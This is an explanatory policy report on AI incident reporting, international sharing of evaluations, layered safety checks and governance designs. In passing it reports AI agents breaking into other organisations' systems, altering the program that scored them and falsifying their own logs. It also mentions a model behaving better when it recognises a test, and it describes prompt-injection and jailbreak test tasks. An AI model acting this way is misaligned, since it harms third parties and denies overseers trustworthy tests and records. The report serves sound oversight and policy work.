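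Anthropic handled its July incidents differently. Its agreement with METR lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. This removes one reason for employees to stay silent, but it covers a single investigation and required the company's consent.

### The case against wider reporting

Officials could receive more reports than they can review. Even if models misbehaved in only 0.01% of responses, the upper limit Anthropic gave for Claude Opus 5, ten million monitored responses a day would mean 1,000 reports daily, nearly four times as many as NASA receives from all of American aviation. California's Office of Emergency Services would have to handle such reports alongside its work on wildfires and earthquakes.

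But most of those attempts don't need separate reports. A developer could send a quarterly count of minor ones with a few examples, and file an individual report only when a model gets into someone else's system or seriously tries to. Under that rule, Anthropic's 141,006 runs would have produced three reports. UK AISI's 19 actions would have needed only one or two, because one agent took most of them in a single line of activity.

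Companies also worry about lawsuits and prosecution. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's models did, it would probably have broken the main US law against hacking. A company's lawyers would be unlikely to encourage a frank account of such an incident. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but that may not reassure the lawyers, because the exemption doesn't stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the report.

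Aviation rules protect the report but not the underlying facts. Under the same rule, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI using its own server logs, but it couldn't use OpenAI's report as evidence against it. A company should lose this protection if it lied in the report or caused the incident deliberately. The protection could hurt victims without good logs, who might have no other evidence. Two of the organisations that Claude broke into had noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, so the law should require developers to notify victims directly, however it treats reports to the government.

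The last objection is that attackers could learn from the reports. A description of how a model got into a company's network might help someone repeat the attack before the company fixes the weakness. The July disclosures handled this fairly well. OpenAI told the maker of the affected software about the flaws, and Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations involved. Before publishing anything, UK AISI notified GitHub, where its agents had been active, and helped remove what they had left behind. A confidential government file of such reports would need strong protection too, since spies would want to read it.

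### What changes in January

The RAISE Act and most of SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. If OpenAI's models attacked another company that February, OpenAI would have three days, instead of the fifteen California now allows, to decide whether the attack met the same unclear definition. New York's new office can write rules, so it could explain how it interprets deception or increased risk. It may have less authority to add near misses that the law leaves out.

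California's first annual summary of incidents is also due from 1 January. It could be nearly empty if developers have read the definition narrowly, which would not mean that nothing happened. The state's review of SB 53's definitions, due by the same date, does not have to cover this one, because in AGORA's copy of the law it covers only the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told KQED in July that he still thought it was strong but did not consider the work finished.

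## How do governments share evaluations and incident reports?

California's law lets officials pass an AI incident report to the federal government and other state agencies, but it doesn't list foreign governments as recipients. If Heron broke into a hospital in Lyon, its developer might have to tell the EU AI Office. A Japanese hospital with the same weakness would get a warning only if somebody chose to send one. Sharing test results across borders is also mostly up to the government or company that holds them.

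### What can governments share?

The table runs roughly from the least sensitive material to the most.

| What a government shares | What the recipient can do with it | Who may lose by it |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods and definitions | Run comparable tests | Almost nobody, unless the method shows how to draw out a dangerous ability |
| Test software | Start testing months earlier | Almost nobody, and the UK and Singapore already publish theirs |
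| Results after release | Compare models and warn users | The developer may lose customers, and the evaluator may lose the developer's trust |
| Results before release | Prepare defences before the launch | The developer may lose secrets to rivals, and its home country may lose part of its lead |
| Access to an unreleased model | Run its own tests | The developer risks theft, and its home country gives up some control over a powerful tool |
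| Incident details | Look for the same attack at home | The developer risks lawsuits, and victims risk a second attack through the same weakness |

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes sorting information by what would happen if it leaked. The UK and US AI safety institutes would share definitions, standards and test software by default, and decide case by case on detailed methods and on results for models already on sale. They would not routinely give a large group of countries early results, model access or detailed reports of cyberattacks on developers, though they might share some of this with a close ally. The two institutes depend on developers' consent, and a company could stop cooperating if it learned that nine other governments had its unreleased model's scores.

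Canada's AI Safety Institute decides what to share based on the audience, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's innovation department (ISED). If its testers found a jailbreak for Heron, the public would learn that the safeguards had failed and roughly how the testers had measured the failure. Trusted governments could get the jailbreak method itself, and the developer would get everything it needed to fix the problem. Biology may call for more caution. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* warns that drawing attention to a possible misuse could be enough to give somebody the idea.

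### Ten members and a new name

Governments share test methods mainly through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It grew out of a statement that governments issued at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and it began work in San Francisco that November as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

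Members of the Network confirmed its new name at a meeting in San Diego in the first week of December 2025, and the UK government published *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* on 9 December. The UK became the Network's coordinator when the name changed. Some accounts of the earlier joint tests use the new name, which makes the change look older than it is. The British and American institutes had dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year.

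The Network can't require developers to hand over models or members to hand over results. Its members agreed to share findings "as appropriate", so each decides which ones to share.

### One model, three scores

The first joint test showed how little governments can learn from each other's scores alone. In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same school mathematics problems to the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The US institute measured 96.4% correct answers, the UK 94.8% and Singapore 89.9%. The error rate measured in Singapore was nearly three times the US rate.

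The three teams exchanged code and transcripts to find out why. They had set different limits on the length of the model's answers, and their software picked out the final answer differently. After they fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

Three teams gave a model the same reading test and got scores ranging from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100. None of them had made a mistake, but the US team had spent longer on its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two had kept their instructions simple, so the scores measured performance under different conditions.

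A government that receives only scores can't tell whether they differ because of the models or because of how the laboratories tested them, so it also needs the code and transcripts. Sharing these was easy for a test of school mathematics, but in a test about nerve agents the transcripts are the most dangerous part. The countries that most need to compare such results will therefore find it hardest to exchange the code and transcripts they need.

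### Ten languages

Singapore led the second exercise, which the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) dates to 10 February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues published the full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in 2026. The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. People and an AI grader separately judged whether each answer was acceptable.

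On average, 85.1% of one model's answers were acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't reveal which model was which. The models usually did a little better in English than in the other languages, though they did worse in English on privacy. They did worst on jailbreaks, where in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time.

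The AI grader disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and the rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. Typically, the model had given a warning and then the harmful information, and the grader had judged the answer safe because of the warning. A tester who relied on the grader would not have noticed these errors. This is a good argument for including countries that build no frontier models, since Kenya's evaluators can catch mistakes in Kiswahili that a British laboratory would miss.

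The numbers are rough because the institutes ran each test once, few people checked each language, and literal translations didn't always suit the culture. Canada's evaluators translated their Cantonese prompts for Hong Kong but judged the answers by Canadian law and customs, and some prompts no longer made sense as tests of misuse.

### Agents

The third exercise, in July 2025, moved from chatbots to agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two agents each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools such as email. Some tasks were openly criminal, and the agent passed if it refused. In others, a harmless task led the agent to a file containing hidden malicious instructions, which it had to ignore. A third group consisted of harmless requests that were risky to carry out, such as posting tweets from a file in which one tweet contained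 a password.

In *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report that the larger agent passed about 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one about 23%. An agent could fail without doing harm if it refused a harmless task or couldn't work the tools, and in English about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in that kind of failure.

Some results were misleading because the tests measured safety and competence together. When a harmless user's task contained hidden malicious instructions, both agents looked safer in Farsi than in English. The Canadian evaluators suspected that the agents couldn't follow malicious instructions well enough in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved. The samples were also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so most of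 the gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

AI graders did worse on agents than they had on chat. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one grader disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks on average, ranging from 15% to 36% depending on the language. The other disagreed on about 28%, ranging from 23% to 41%. The graders were usually too lenient. For example, an agent might begin a fraud and then stop to ask the user for a missing detail, which people marked as a failure but some graders marked as a pass. If a grader disagreed with people on 23% of tasks and every disagreement was a wrong pass, a true pass rate of 46% would appear to be 69%.

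Evaluators from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran the cybersecurity part, using two open-weight models and two public hacking tests. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt made almost no difference. But UK AISI found that a limit of 50 million tokens made a very large difference with the stronger models of 2026. Countries that agree on a common limit will therefore need to keep revising it, or they will all underestimate new models by the same amount.

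The American institute helped lead the 2024 pilot, but the reports on the two later exercises don't list it as a participant. The United States is still a member of the Network, and most of the leading developers are based there.

### From experiments to guidance

On 12 February 2026, the members published eight points of agreement, listed in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before running it, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report their uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures. They did not settle what evaluators should share or withhold, or how to test a whole product rather than the model inside it.

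Their first guide to best practice followed in July, when they met in Seoul. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guide covers the choice of tests, comparable settings, ways to draw out a model's abilities, and logs. The next guidance will focus on agents.

The Canadian paper on disclosure gives an example of why such advice is needed. If a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly may be no better, but a minister who saw only the two scores would probably think it was better.

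The guidance makes results easier to compare, but it binds nobody, and it can't help an evaluator that has no model to test.

### Washington withholds models from London

UK AISI has always depended on developers voluntarily giving it access to their models. Eight developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let it check their models before launch, but The Logic reported a year later that the institute had struggled to get access. By 2026 it was regularly testing the leading American models.

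In September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to UK AISI. The announcement described the model as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". On 24 September, Politico reported that Anthropic had withheld the model because the White House had asked it and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers until the US government had finished its own tests.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

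The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before allies received the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A senior official told Politico that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies". UK AISI had tested Mythos in April, so if the policy already existed then, it allowed some British testing.

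On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that developers could again give UK AISI early access. Reuters' summary, carried by the Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), included no comment from the White House or the companies. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, and covered unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Both the request and its reversal became public through newspapers, so outsiders can't tell whether Britain accepted any conditions.

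The White House's concern was reasonable, because every extra laboratory is another place where someone could steal a model. But Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the developers' own security would not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If so, keeping the models out of one allied laboratory removes only a small part of the risk.

The delay could also mean that UK AISI got a model only when everyone else did, if American tests took 30 days and the developer launched the next morning. If the two governments tested at the same time, UK AISI would have a month to find weaknesses that the developer could fix before the launch. UK AISI also had a better public record than CAISI of finding such weaknesses.

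UK AISI effectively needs permission from both the developer and the US government. A British law could secure the developer's permission by making a test a condition of selling the model in Britain, much as the EU can demand access from companies that sell there. But it could not override an American export order, and a developer facing conflicting demands would probably obey the US government and stop selling in Britain. A treaty could secure the US government's permission, but an ordinary agreement may not. The two governments signed an ordinary agreement in 2024 to share information and develop tests together, and it did not prevent the September request.

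### A shared list of incidents

Governments have made less progress on sharing incident reports than on sharing evaluations. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a public monitor that gathers news stories about AI and sorts them into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could have.

The OECD's entry on the Hugging Face break-in, *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears*, shows the weakness of this approach. An AI system wrote the summary, which dates the attack to 22 July, more than a week after it happened. The page includes a warning not to treat its contents as the official view of the OECD or its members.

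The OECD's monitor is built on news reports, so it can't include incidents that journalists don't know about. It could not have listed Anthropic's break-ins until the company disclosed them, about three months after the first. A rise in entries may also reflect more press interest in AI rather than more accidents.

The OECD's other project is a common framework for reporting incidents, published in February 2025. It sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, including what happened, who was harmed and what kind of system was involved. Countries can adapt it to their own laws. If France and California both used it, officials could tell when two reports described the same event and count it once. California's current form has only four items, so its reports would leave most of the OECD's fields blank. The framework doesn't provide for collecting reports or oblige anyone to send them.

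In an emergency, the hospital in Japan would need only a short warning about which software Heron attacked and what signs to look for. This would reveal few of the developer's secrets, and the national teams that already exchange alerts about ordinary cyberattacks could pass the warning on within hours.

### China

China belongs to neither the Network nor the OECD, but it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and nominated a member of the expert panel for the first *International AI Safety Report*. In 2025, Chinese institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, and the Chinese government proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai.

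Other countries can test many Chinese models without asking, because the developers publish the weights. CAISI did this with DeepSeek. But evaluators can download a model only after its release, when it is too late to prevent misuse, and they can't learn about accidents inside the company from the weights. If an unreleased Chinese model broke into a Korean port's computers, South Korea would have to work out the source from its own server logs, as Hugging Face tried to do in July.

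Western governments have good reason not to give China early results or model access, since these could help Chinese developers catch up. The case for withholding incident warnings is much weaker. In April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing about the explosion at Chernobyl until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, the Soviet Union and the United States had both signed a convention that requires prompt notice of any accident likely to send dangerous radiation across a border, and neither had to reveal anything about its weapons.

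### What nuclear power and aviation do

Two UN-linked bodies have spent decades on similar problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel.

| Body | Power to inspect | Treatment of secrets | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Inspects nuclear sites in countries that have signed agreements with it | Keeps detailed findings confidential; a country may shield sensitive equipment during some visits | Can report a country to the UN Security Council |
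| ICAO | Audits how well governments supervise aviation, but not the airlines themselves | Publishes audit scores and serious concerns; its rules restrict the release of cockpit recordings | None of its own, but countries can refuse flights |
| The Network | None | Each member decides what to share | None |

The IAEA has by far the strongest powers, but its inspectors still missed Iraq's work on a bomb before the 1991 Gulf War. They regularly visited the sites that Iraq had declared, while the work went on at sites it had not declared. The agency later drew up an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. An AI inspectorate that examined only released models would repeat the mistake, because it would miss models that developers use only internally.

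Enforcing arms-control inspections depends on politics. North Korea expelled international nuclear inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty weeks later, and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty's five recognised nuclear powers, which can each veto action by the Security Council, choose which of their sites to open to inspection. An AI treaty that made the same exception for the leading powers would exempt the United States and China, where nearly all frontier developers are. Model weights are also much easier to copy and hide than uranium.

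Aviation is a closer match for AI because private companies sell the product across borders and an accident in one country damages confidence in it everywhere. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) can't ground an airline, but governments act on its warnings. In 2015 it published a serious concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating. Thailand risked losing tourists, so it reformed its regulator, and ICAO lifted the warning two years later.

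ICAO's accident rules would be useful for AI too. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft may take part. After the second 737 MAX crash, Ethiopia led the investigation, American investigators joined, and a French laboratory read the flight recorders. Ethiopia published a preliminary report less than a month after the crash.

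Under the same rule, France would lead the inquiry into Heron's attack on the hospital in Lyon, and the United States could send experts. The developer would supply its logs but, unlike OpenAI with METR in July, could not choose which weeks the investigators examined. It would lose some privacy, and the rules would have to protect its trade secrets. In return, it would face one investigation with agreed procedures, instead of what might be a separate one in every country Heron had reached.

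### The Manchester Compact

Burnham hopes the largest economies will agree on some of this in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20. In a speech on 30 November, published by the Prime Minister's Office, he called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The "Manchester Compact" he proposed would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Business Quarter reported that Burnham indicated these principles should come before a dedicated British AI law.

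The G20 has a clear advantage over the Network because China is a member. The United States and the EU also belong, so the group includes the governments of nearly all frontier developers. However, Singapore and Kenya, which contributed a great deal to the joint tests, are not members in their own right.

Incident disclosure looks like the easiest of the four subjects. Each country could name an office that is always open and promise to warn another country within a day when a model from its own territory breaks into a system there. This would cost very little, and no one would have to hand over a model.

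Independent checks will be much harder, because governments would have to agree on whose testers to trust. In September the United States would not let even British testers see new models first, and it is unlikely to welcome Chinese testers. President Trump also prefers American developers to police themselves. G20 declarations aren't legally binding, and because the group works by consensus, any member that dislikes a firm promise to share can insist on qualifying it with "as appropriate".

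## Do several layers of checks make the whole safer?

Even if governments share very little, Heron could still face several checks at home. Suppose its developer, an outside auditor and a government laboratory all test it before launch, and each of them misses 20% of dangerous models. If the misses are independent, so that one tester's mistake makes another's no more likely, the share of dangerous models that gets past all three is:

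0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%

Of 1,000 dangerous models, 8 would get through, compared with 200 if only one tester had looked.

Now suppose half of each tester's misses come from one shared cause. For example, all three use the same hacking test, and a flaw in it hides the danger in 10% of dangerous models. Among the other 90%, each tester independently misses one in nine. Each still misses 20% overall, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. But the share that gets past all three is now:

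0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.101, or about 10.1%

That means 101 models get through instead of 8, although no tester has become worse. A fourth tester using the same test would stop only one more. Improving the test so that it failed to reveal the danger in only 5% of models would stop about 50 more.

When a single cause defeats several checks at once, engineers call it a common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, gives a formula for this with two safety barriers and notes that even an unlikely shared cause can account for most joint failures when the barriers are otherwise reliable. If three checks each failed independently 1% of the time, all three would fail together once in a million cases. A shared cause that struck once in a thousand cases would make a joint failure about a thousand times more likely.

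Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven techniques for making AI models behave safely and tentatively concluded that many of them share weaknesses. They argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different circumstances from the rest. The same holds for the three testers. Suppose the laboratory replaces the shared test with a less reliable one of its own, which misses 40% of dangerous models regardless of whether the other testers catch them. The developer and the auditor together still miss 11.1%, and the laboratory now catches 60% of those, so 4.4% get through. Although the laboratory is now twice as likely to miss a dangerous model, the three checks together miss less than half as many as before.

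These percentages are invented. To get real ones, someone would have to plant known dangers in models, have several evaluators look for them separately, and count how often all the evaluators missed the same one.

### What could make the checks fail together?

Evaluators borrow tests from one another because good ones take months to build. The UK and Singapore publish test software that others can use, and any flaw in it affects everyone who uses it. A model that recognises a popular test and behaves better as a result could mislead every evaluator who relies on that test.

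There are also few evaluators. METR has staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Irregular worked on security tests for both companies, so one organisation's mistake could affect two leading developers. Separate organisations may also make the same mistakes. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program separately. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than independent errors would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) attributes this to people with similar training making similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. It also describes a recent repeat of the experiment with 48 versions written by AI coding agents, which also shared many failures. Evaluators now use AI models to grade answers and read logs, so a second evaluator may add little if both rely on the same model.

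The developer's information is probably the most important shared cause. An auditor, a government laboratory and a state regulator may all work from the developer's logs. If Heron's developer failed to record a break-in, all three could miss it.

Something close to this happened at OpenAI in July. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a United Nations scientific panel's finding that the agents altered the program that scored them and falsified their own activity logs. The test and the logs were meant to be separate checks, but the same agents tampered with both. Hugging Face noticed the attack through its own monitoring, which the agents had not managed to falsify.

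### How one check can weaken another

People check less carefully when they think somebody else is checking. Khan points out that the annual audit in OpenAI's proposed federal law would test whether a developer had followed its own safety framework, but not whether its public report was complete or its redactions were justified. A reader who knew that Heron's developer had passed its audit might trust the report anyway.

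Some checks also depend on others that do not exist yet. Khan says the blueprint lists duties that actually have to be introduced in sequence. The audits need qualified auditors, whom CAISI would first have to certify. The safety reports need agreed ways to measure dangers such as loss of control, and CAISI would have to develop these with the companies it was measuring. If Congress made all the duties binding on the same day, companies could formally comply years before the checks were of much use.

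Secrecy can keep evidence from the people who need it to check a model. An NSA analyst might know that Heron is much better at hacking than its developer's tests suggest, but be unable to tell the auditor judging those tests, who has no security clearance. Government agencies also have trouble sharing information with each other. Khan notes that CAISI would need clearances for its staff and channels for other agencies' classified data, and that neither exists in usable form.

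A company can also use the fact that it passed one check to defend itself against another. If a hospital sued Heron's developer after an attack, the developer could reply that CAISI had evaluated the model and that the company had followed every recommendation. OpenAI's blueprint rejects blanket protection from lawsuits, but Khan observes that it leaves open whether compliance would be a complete defence or only evidence of care. If compliance were a complete defence, the lawsuit would fail even if CAISI had made a mistake.

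Simply having a supervisor can reassure people too much. Before Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend in 2023, the Swiss financial regulator had expressed concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

### How checks can strengthen one another

Incident reports can help evaluators correct their tests. OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its old test records, where it found three real break-ins and later a fourth. Evaluators can now check their test environments for the same weaknesses. In the example above, this is like repairing the flaw in the shared test, which helps far more than adding a fourth tester.

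Records become more useful when someone re-examines them with a new question. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. An outside auditor who had asked about unexplained traffic in June might have shortened that delay of about two months.

Logs can also help settle disputes. David Sacks and Anthropic still disagree about how serious Amazon's method for getting around Fable's safeguards was. If an independent tester had received Amazon's transcripts and the hash of the model's weights, it could have rerun the method on the same model and on competing models. Everyone would then have had the same facts, though officials would still have had to decide how much danger was acceptable.

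### One authority or several?

A central authority could notice patterns that no single company can see. Suppose a jailbreak works on Heron in March and on a rival's model in April. Each developer fixes its own model and takes no further action. An agency that received both reports could warn the other developers in May. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) bases its case for a central coordinator on this advantage.

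But the authority's mistakes would reach everyone, just as the flaw in the shared test did. Officials could also misuse it. Mehta describes how they might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities, force companies to help the intelligence services, or punish those that had fallen out of favour. With only one agency, a company could not easily go elsewhere. Agarwal and Nene (2025) also object, in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*, that hospitals and telephone networks need different tests, and that each already has a regulator that understands it better than a general AI agency would.

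The alternative is to have several partly independent centres of control, which political scientists call "polycentric" governance. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that each centre has its own way to exert control. A developer can publish who has the power to stop a release. A legislature can refuse to fund a military programme until it says who is responsible for its AI. A pension fund can refuse to invest, and a hospital can refuse to buy. Each can act without waiting for the others, and a company that captured one would still face the rest.

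If Heron needs approval from only one of five centres, its developer can choose whichever seems most lenient, a practice called forum shopping. Requiring approval from all five prevents this, but the developer then has to pay for five checks. At the lowest estimate for a basic audit, that would total $1.5 million, a heavy bill for a start-up.

Companies that try to coordinate among themselves may also run into competition law. If five developers agreed to delay their models until all had passed a common test, a competition authority might see this as rivals agreeing to restrict supply. Exchanging warnings about attacks is easier to defend than agreeing on launch dates. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) mentions protection from competition law for companies that share information about cyber threats. A government could reduce the risk by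 setting the common test and the waiting period itself.

### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, each country keeps its authority but accepts the others' results. Bank regulation works partly like this. The Basel Committee, with members from 28 jurisdictions, sets common standards, and national supervisors apply them. Mehta proposes a similar arrangement for AI, in which CAISI, UK AISI and the EU AI Office would use the same form for reports and recognise one another's work.

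This would avoid a great deal of duplicated effort. If UK AISI had spent three weeks testing Heron's hacking ability, French experts could test something else. There would also be fewer copies of an unreleased model for thieves to steal.

But if France relied on Britain's test, it would miss whatever Britain missed. If each country ran its own test and each independently missed 20% of dangerous models, only 4% would get past both, compared with 20% under a single shared test. Developers could also seek out the most lenient country in the scheme. Khan adds that a single set of audit standards would be easier for the industry to shape than several competing sets.

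A reasonable compromise would be for countries to accept each other's results for routine tests and repeat a random sample of them, as the college engineers did in Gujarat. Their first joint test showed that they would have to exchange code and transcripts as well as scores. For the worst dangers, a second test using a different method is probably worth the extra cost.

### Should a federal law replace state laws?

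In the United States, a federal law can override state laws on the same subject (preemption), and members of Congress proposed several such laws in 2026. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. It would override a California law that requires companies to publish summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July, Obernolte and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depend on the developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want to avoid rules that differ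 from state to state. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, but they disagreed about who should run the safety tests (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The best argument for a single rule is that it would let a developer's engineers spend their time on safety instead of on several versions of the same paperwork. Heron's developer, for example, could soon have to report an incident to offices in three states, not all by the same deadline. States have also done much of the experimenting already, so Congress could copy what worked. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, found that the states' most ambitious bills had failed, while modest ones that resembled existing industry practice had become law.

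The main objection is that Congress can override state laws long before CAISI is ready to replace them, a timing problem that Khan sees in OpenAI's blueprint. If Congress overrode California's SB 53 in 2027 and the federal tests began in 2029, developers would face neither for two years.

However, state laws are a weaker backup than one might expect from their number, because California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically. An incident that falls outside one law therefore falls outside all three, which is a common-cause failure. Replacing these narrow definitions with one better federal definition would be an improvement, as long as the federal definition was working before the state ones were removed.

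LawAI, a legal research institute, took a similar view of the June draft. It called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but said Congress should not pass it as written. It wanted the bill to override fewer state laws and give the federal government somewhat stronger powers. The Washington Examiner reported that groups representing industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft. Congress could meet the timing objection by keeping each state rule in force until its federal replacement is operating.

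### An early-warning system modelled on bank regulation

Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators mostly checked whether each bank was sound by itself and paid less attention to the bet that many banks shared. Mehta thinks AI oversight has the same gap and proposes a system for models that developers use internally, with one part for reports and another for precautions.

Developers, outside testers and government evaluators would report dangerous capabilities, thefts and signs that a model was escaping control to a coordinator. In the American version, the Commerce Department's export control bureau would receive the reports and CAISI would assess them. They would pass each report to a group of specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, or theft and sabotage. Each group would have agreed in advance how to respond, such as by cutting a model off from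 the network. The coordinator would also look for connections between reports, such as one type of jailbreak working at two companies within a short period.

Three measurements would determine how many precautions a model needs. The first estimates how much damage the model could do:

damage potential = training computation × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are scores from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely used models. Mehta works through an imaginary Model X, trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Its autonomy is about 0.70 and its reach about 0.15, and multiplying the three numbers gives 3.15 × 10²⁵, which is below the threshold of 5 × 10²⁵ for the strictest precautions. But its developer has disclosed only part of what the model can do, so the coordinator uses the cautious end of each range, 0.85 and 0.25. This raises the result to 6.4 × 10²⁵, above the threshold,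 which the developer could have avoided by disclosing more.

The next measurement is hours of testing, weighted by how independent the testers were and how much access they had.

| Who tested Model X | Hours | Independence | Access | Hours that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractors | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
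| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

Model X has 588 of the 1,000 weighted hours it needs. It also scores 0.62, below the minimum of 0.75, on a test of whether its safe behaviour holds up under pressure. It therefore loses most of its network access and its ability to change production software, and its developer can't give it more users or tools until independent evaluators have examined it.

Independent work gets more weight but isn't required. The developer could make up the missing 412 hours by having its own team work about 1,370 more, without letting in any new outsiders. If that team had a blind spot, the extra hours would not remove it. Mehta wants to discount repeated work but has no rule for doing so yet. The damage formula has a similar weakness. A model with the same abilities as Model X that took only 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train would score 1.7 × 10²⁵, well below the threshold, unless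 regulators adjusted the figure for better training methods.

Almost every part of the proposal is untested. Mehta describes the weights and thresholds as illustrative and plans exercises to calibrate them. Neither the export control bureau nor CAISI has a mandate to collect the reports it would require. Regulators needed decades of bank reports before they could measure how banks' risks were connected, and nobody has comparable data on AI companies. Banks also found ways to make their assets look safer than they were, so regulators limited how far a bank's own calculations could reduce its capital requirements. Mehta expects AI developers to try this too and proposes standard scoring tables and audits to catch them.

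The comparison with banks fails in other ways, as Mehta acknowledges. Inspectors have no equivalent of a balance sheet for checking a model's capabilities. Once a dangerous model has spread, no institution can respond as a central bank does when it lends money to stop a panic. Mehta also concedes that precise-looking ratios could give false assurance. Of the three designs examined here, though, this is the only one intended to find shared causes of failure across companies.

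### From a law to a certificate

Agarwal and Nene propose a framework for turning a general law into a test that someone can run. It has five layers, but "layer" here means something different from the five layers discussed so far. Governments pass a law, and standards bodies turn it into requirements and then into test procedures. Researchers and companies build the tools and measurements. Finally, developers or auditors certify that a system has passed.

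Agarwal and Nene applied the framework to two subjects. For fairness, they found laws, standards and plenty of free software, but few independent certification schemes. For incident reporting, they found gaps at every layer, including the lack of any certification scheme. Existing databases of AI incidents used different definitions and checked reports in different ways, which made them hard to combine. State laws that now require developers to report incidents have filled part of the legal gap.

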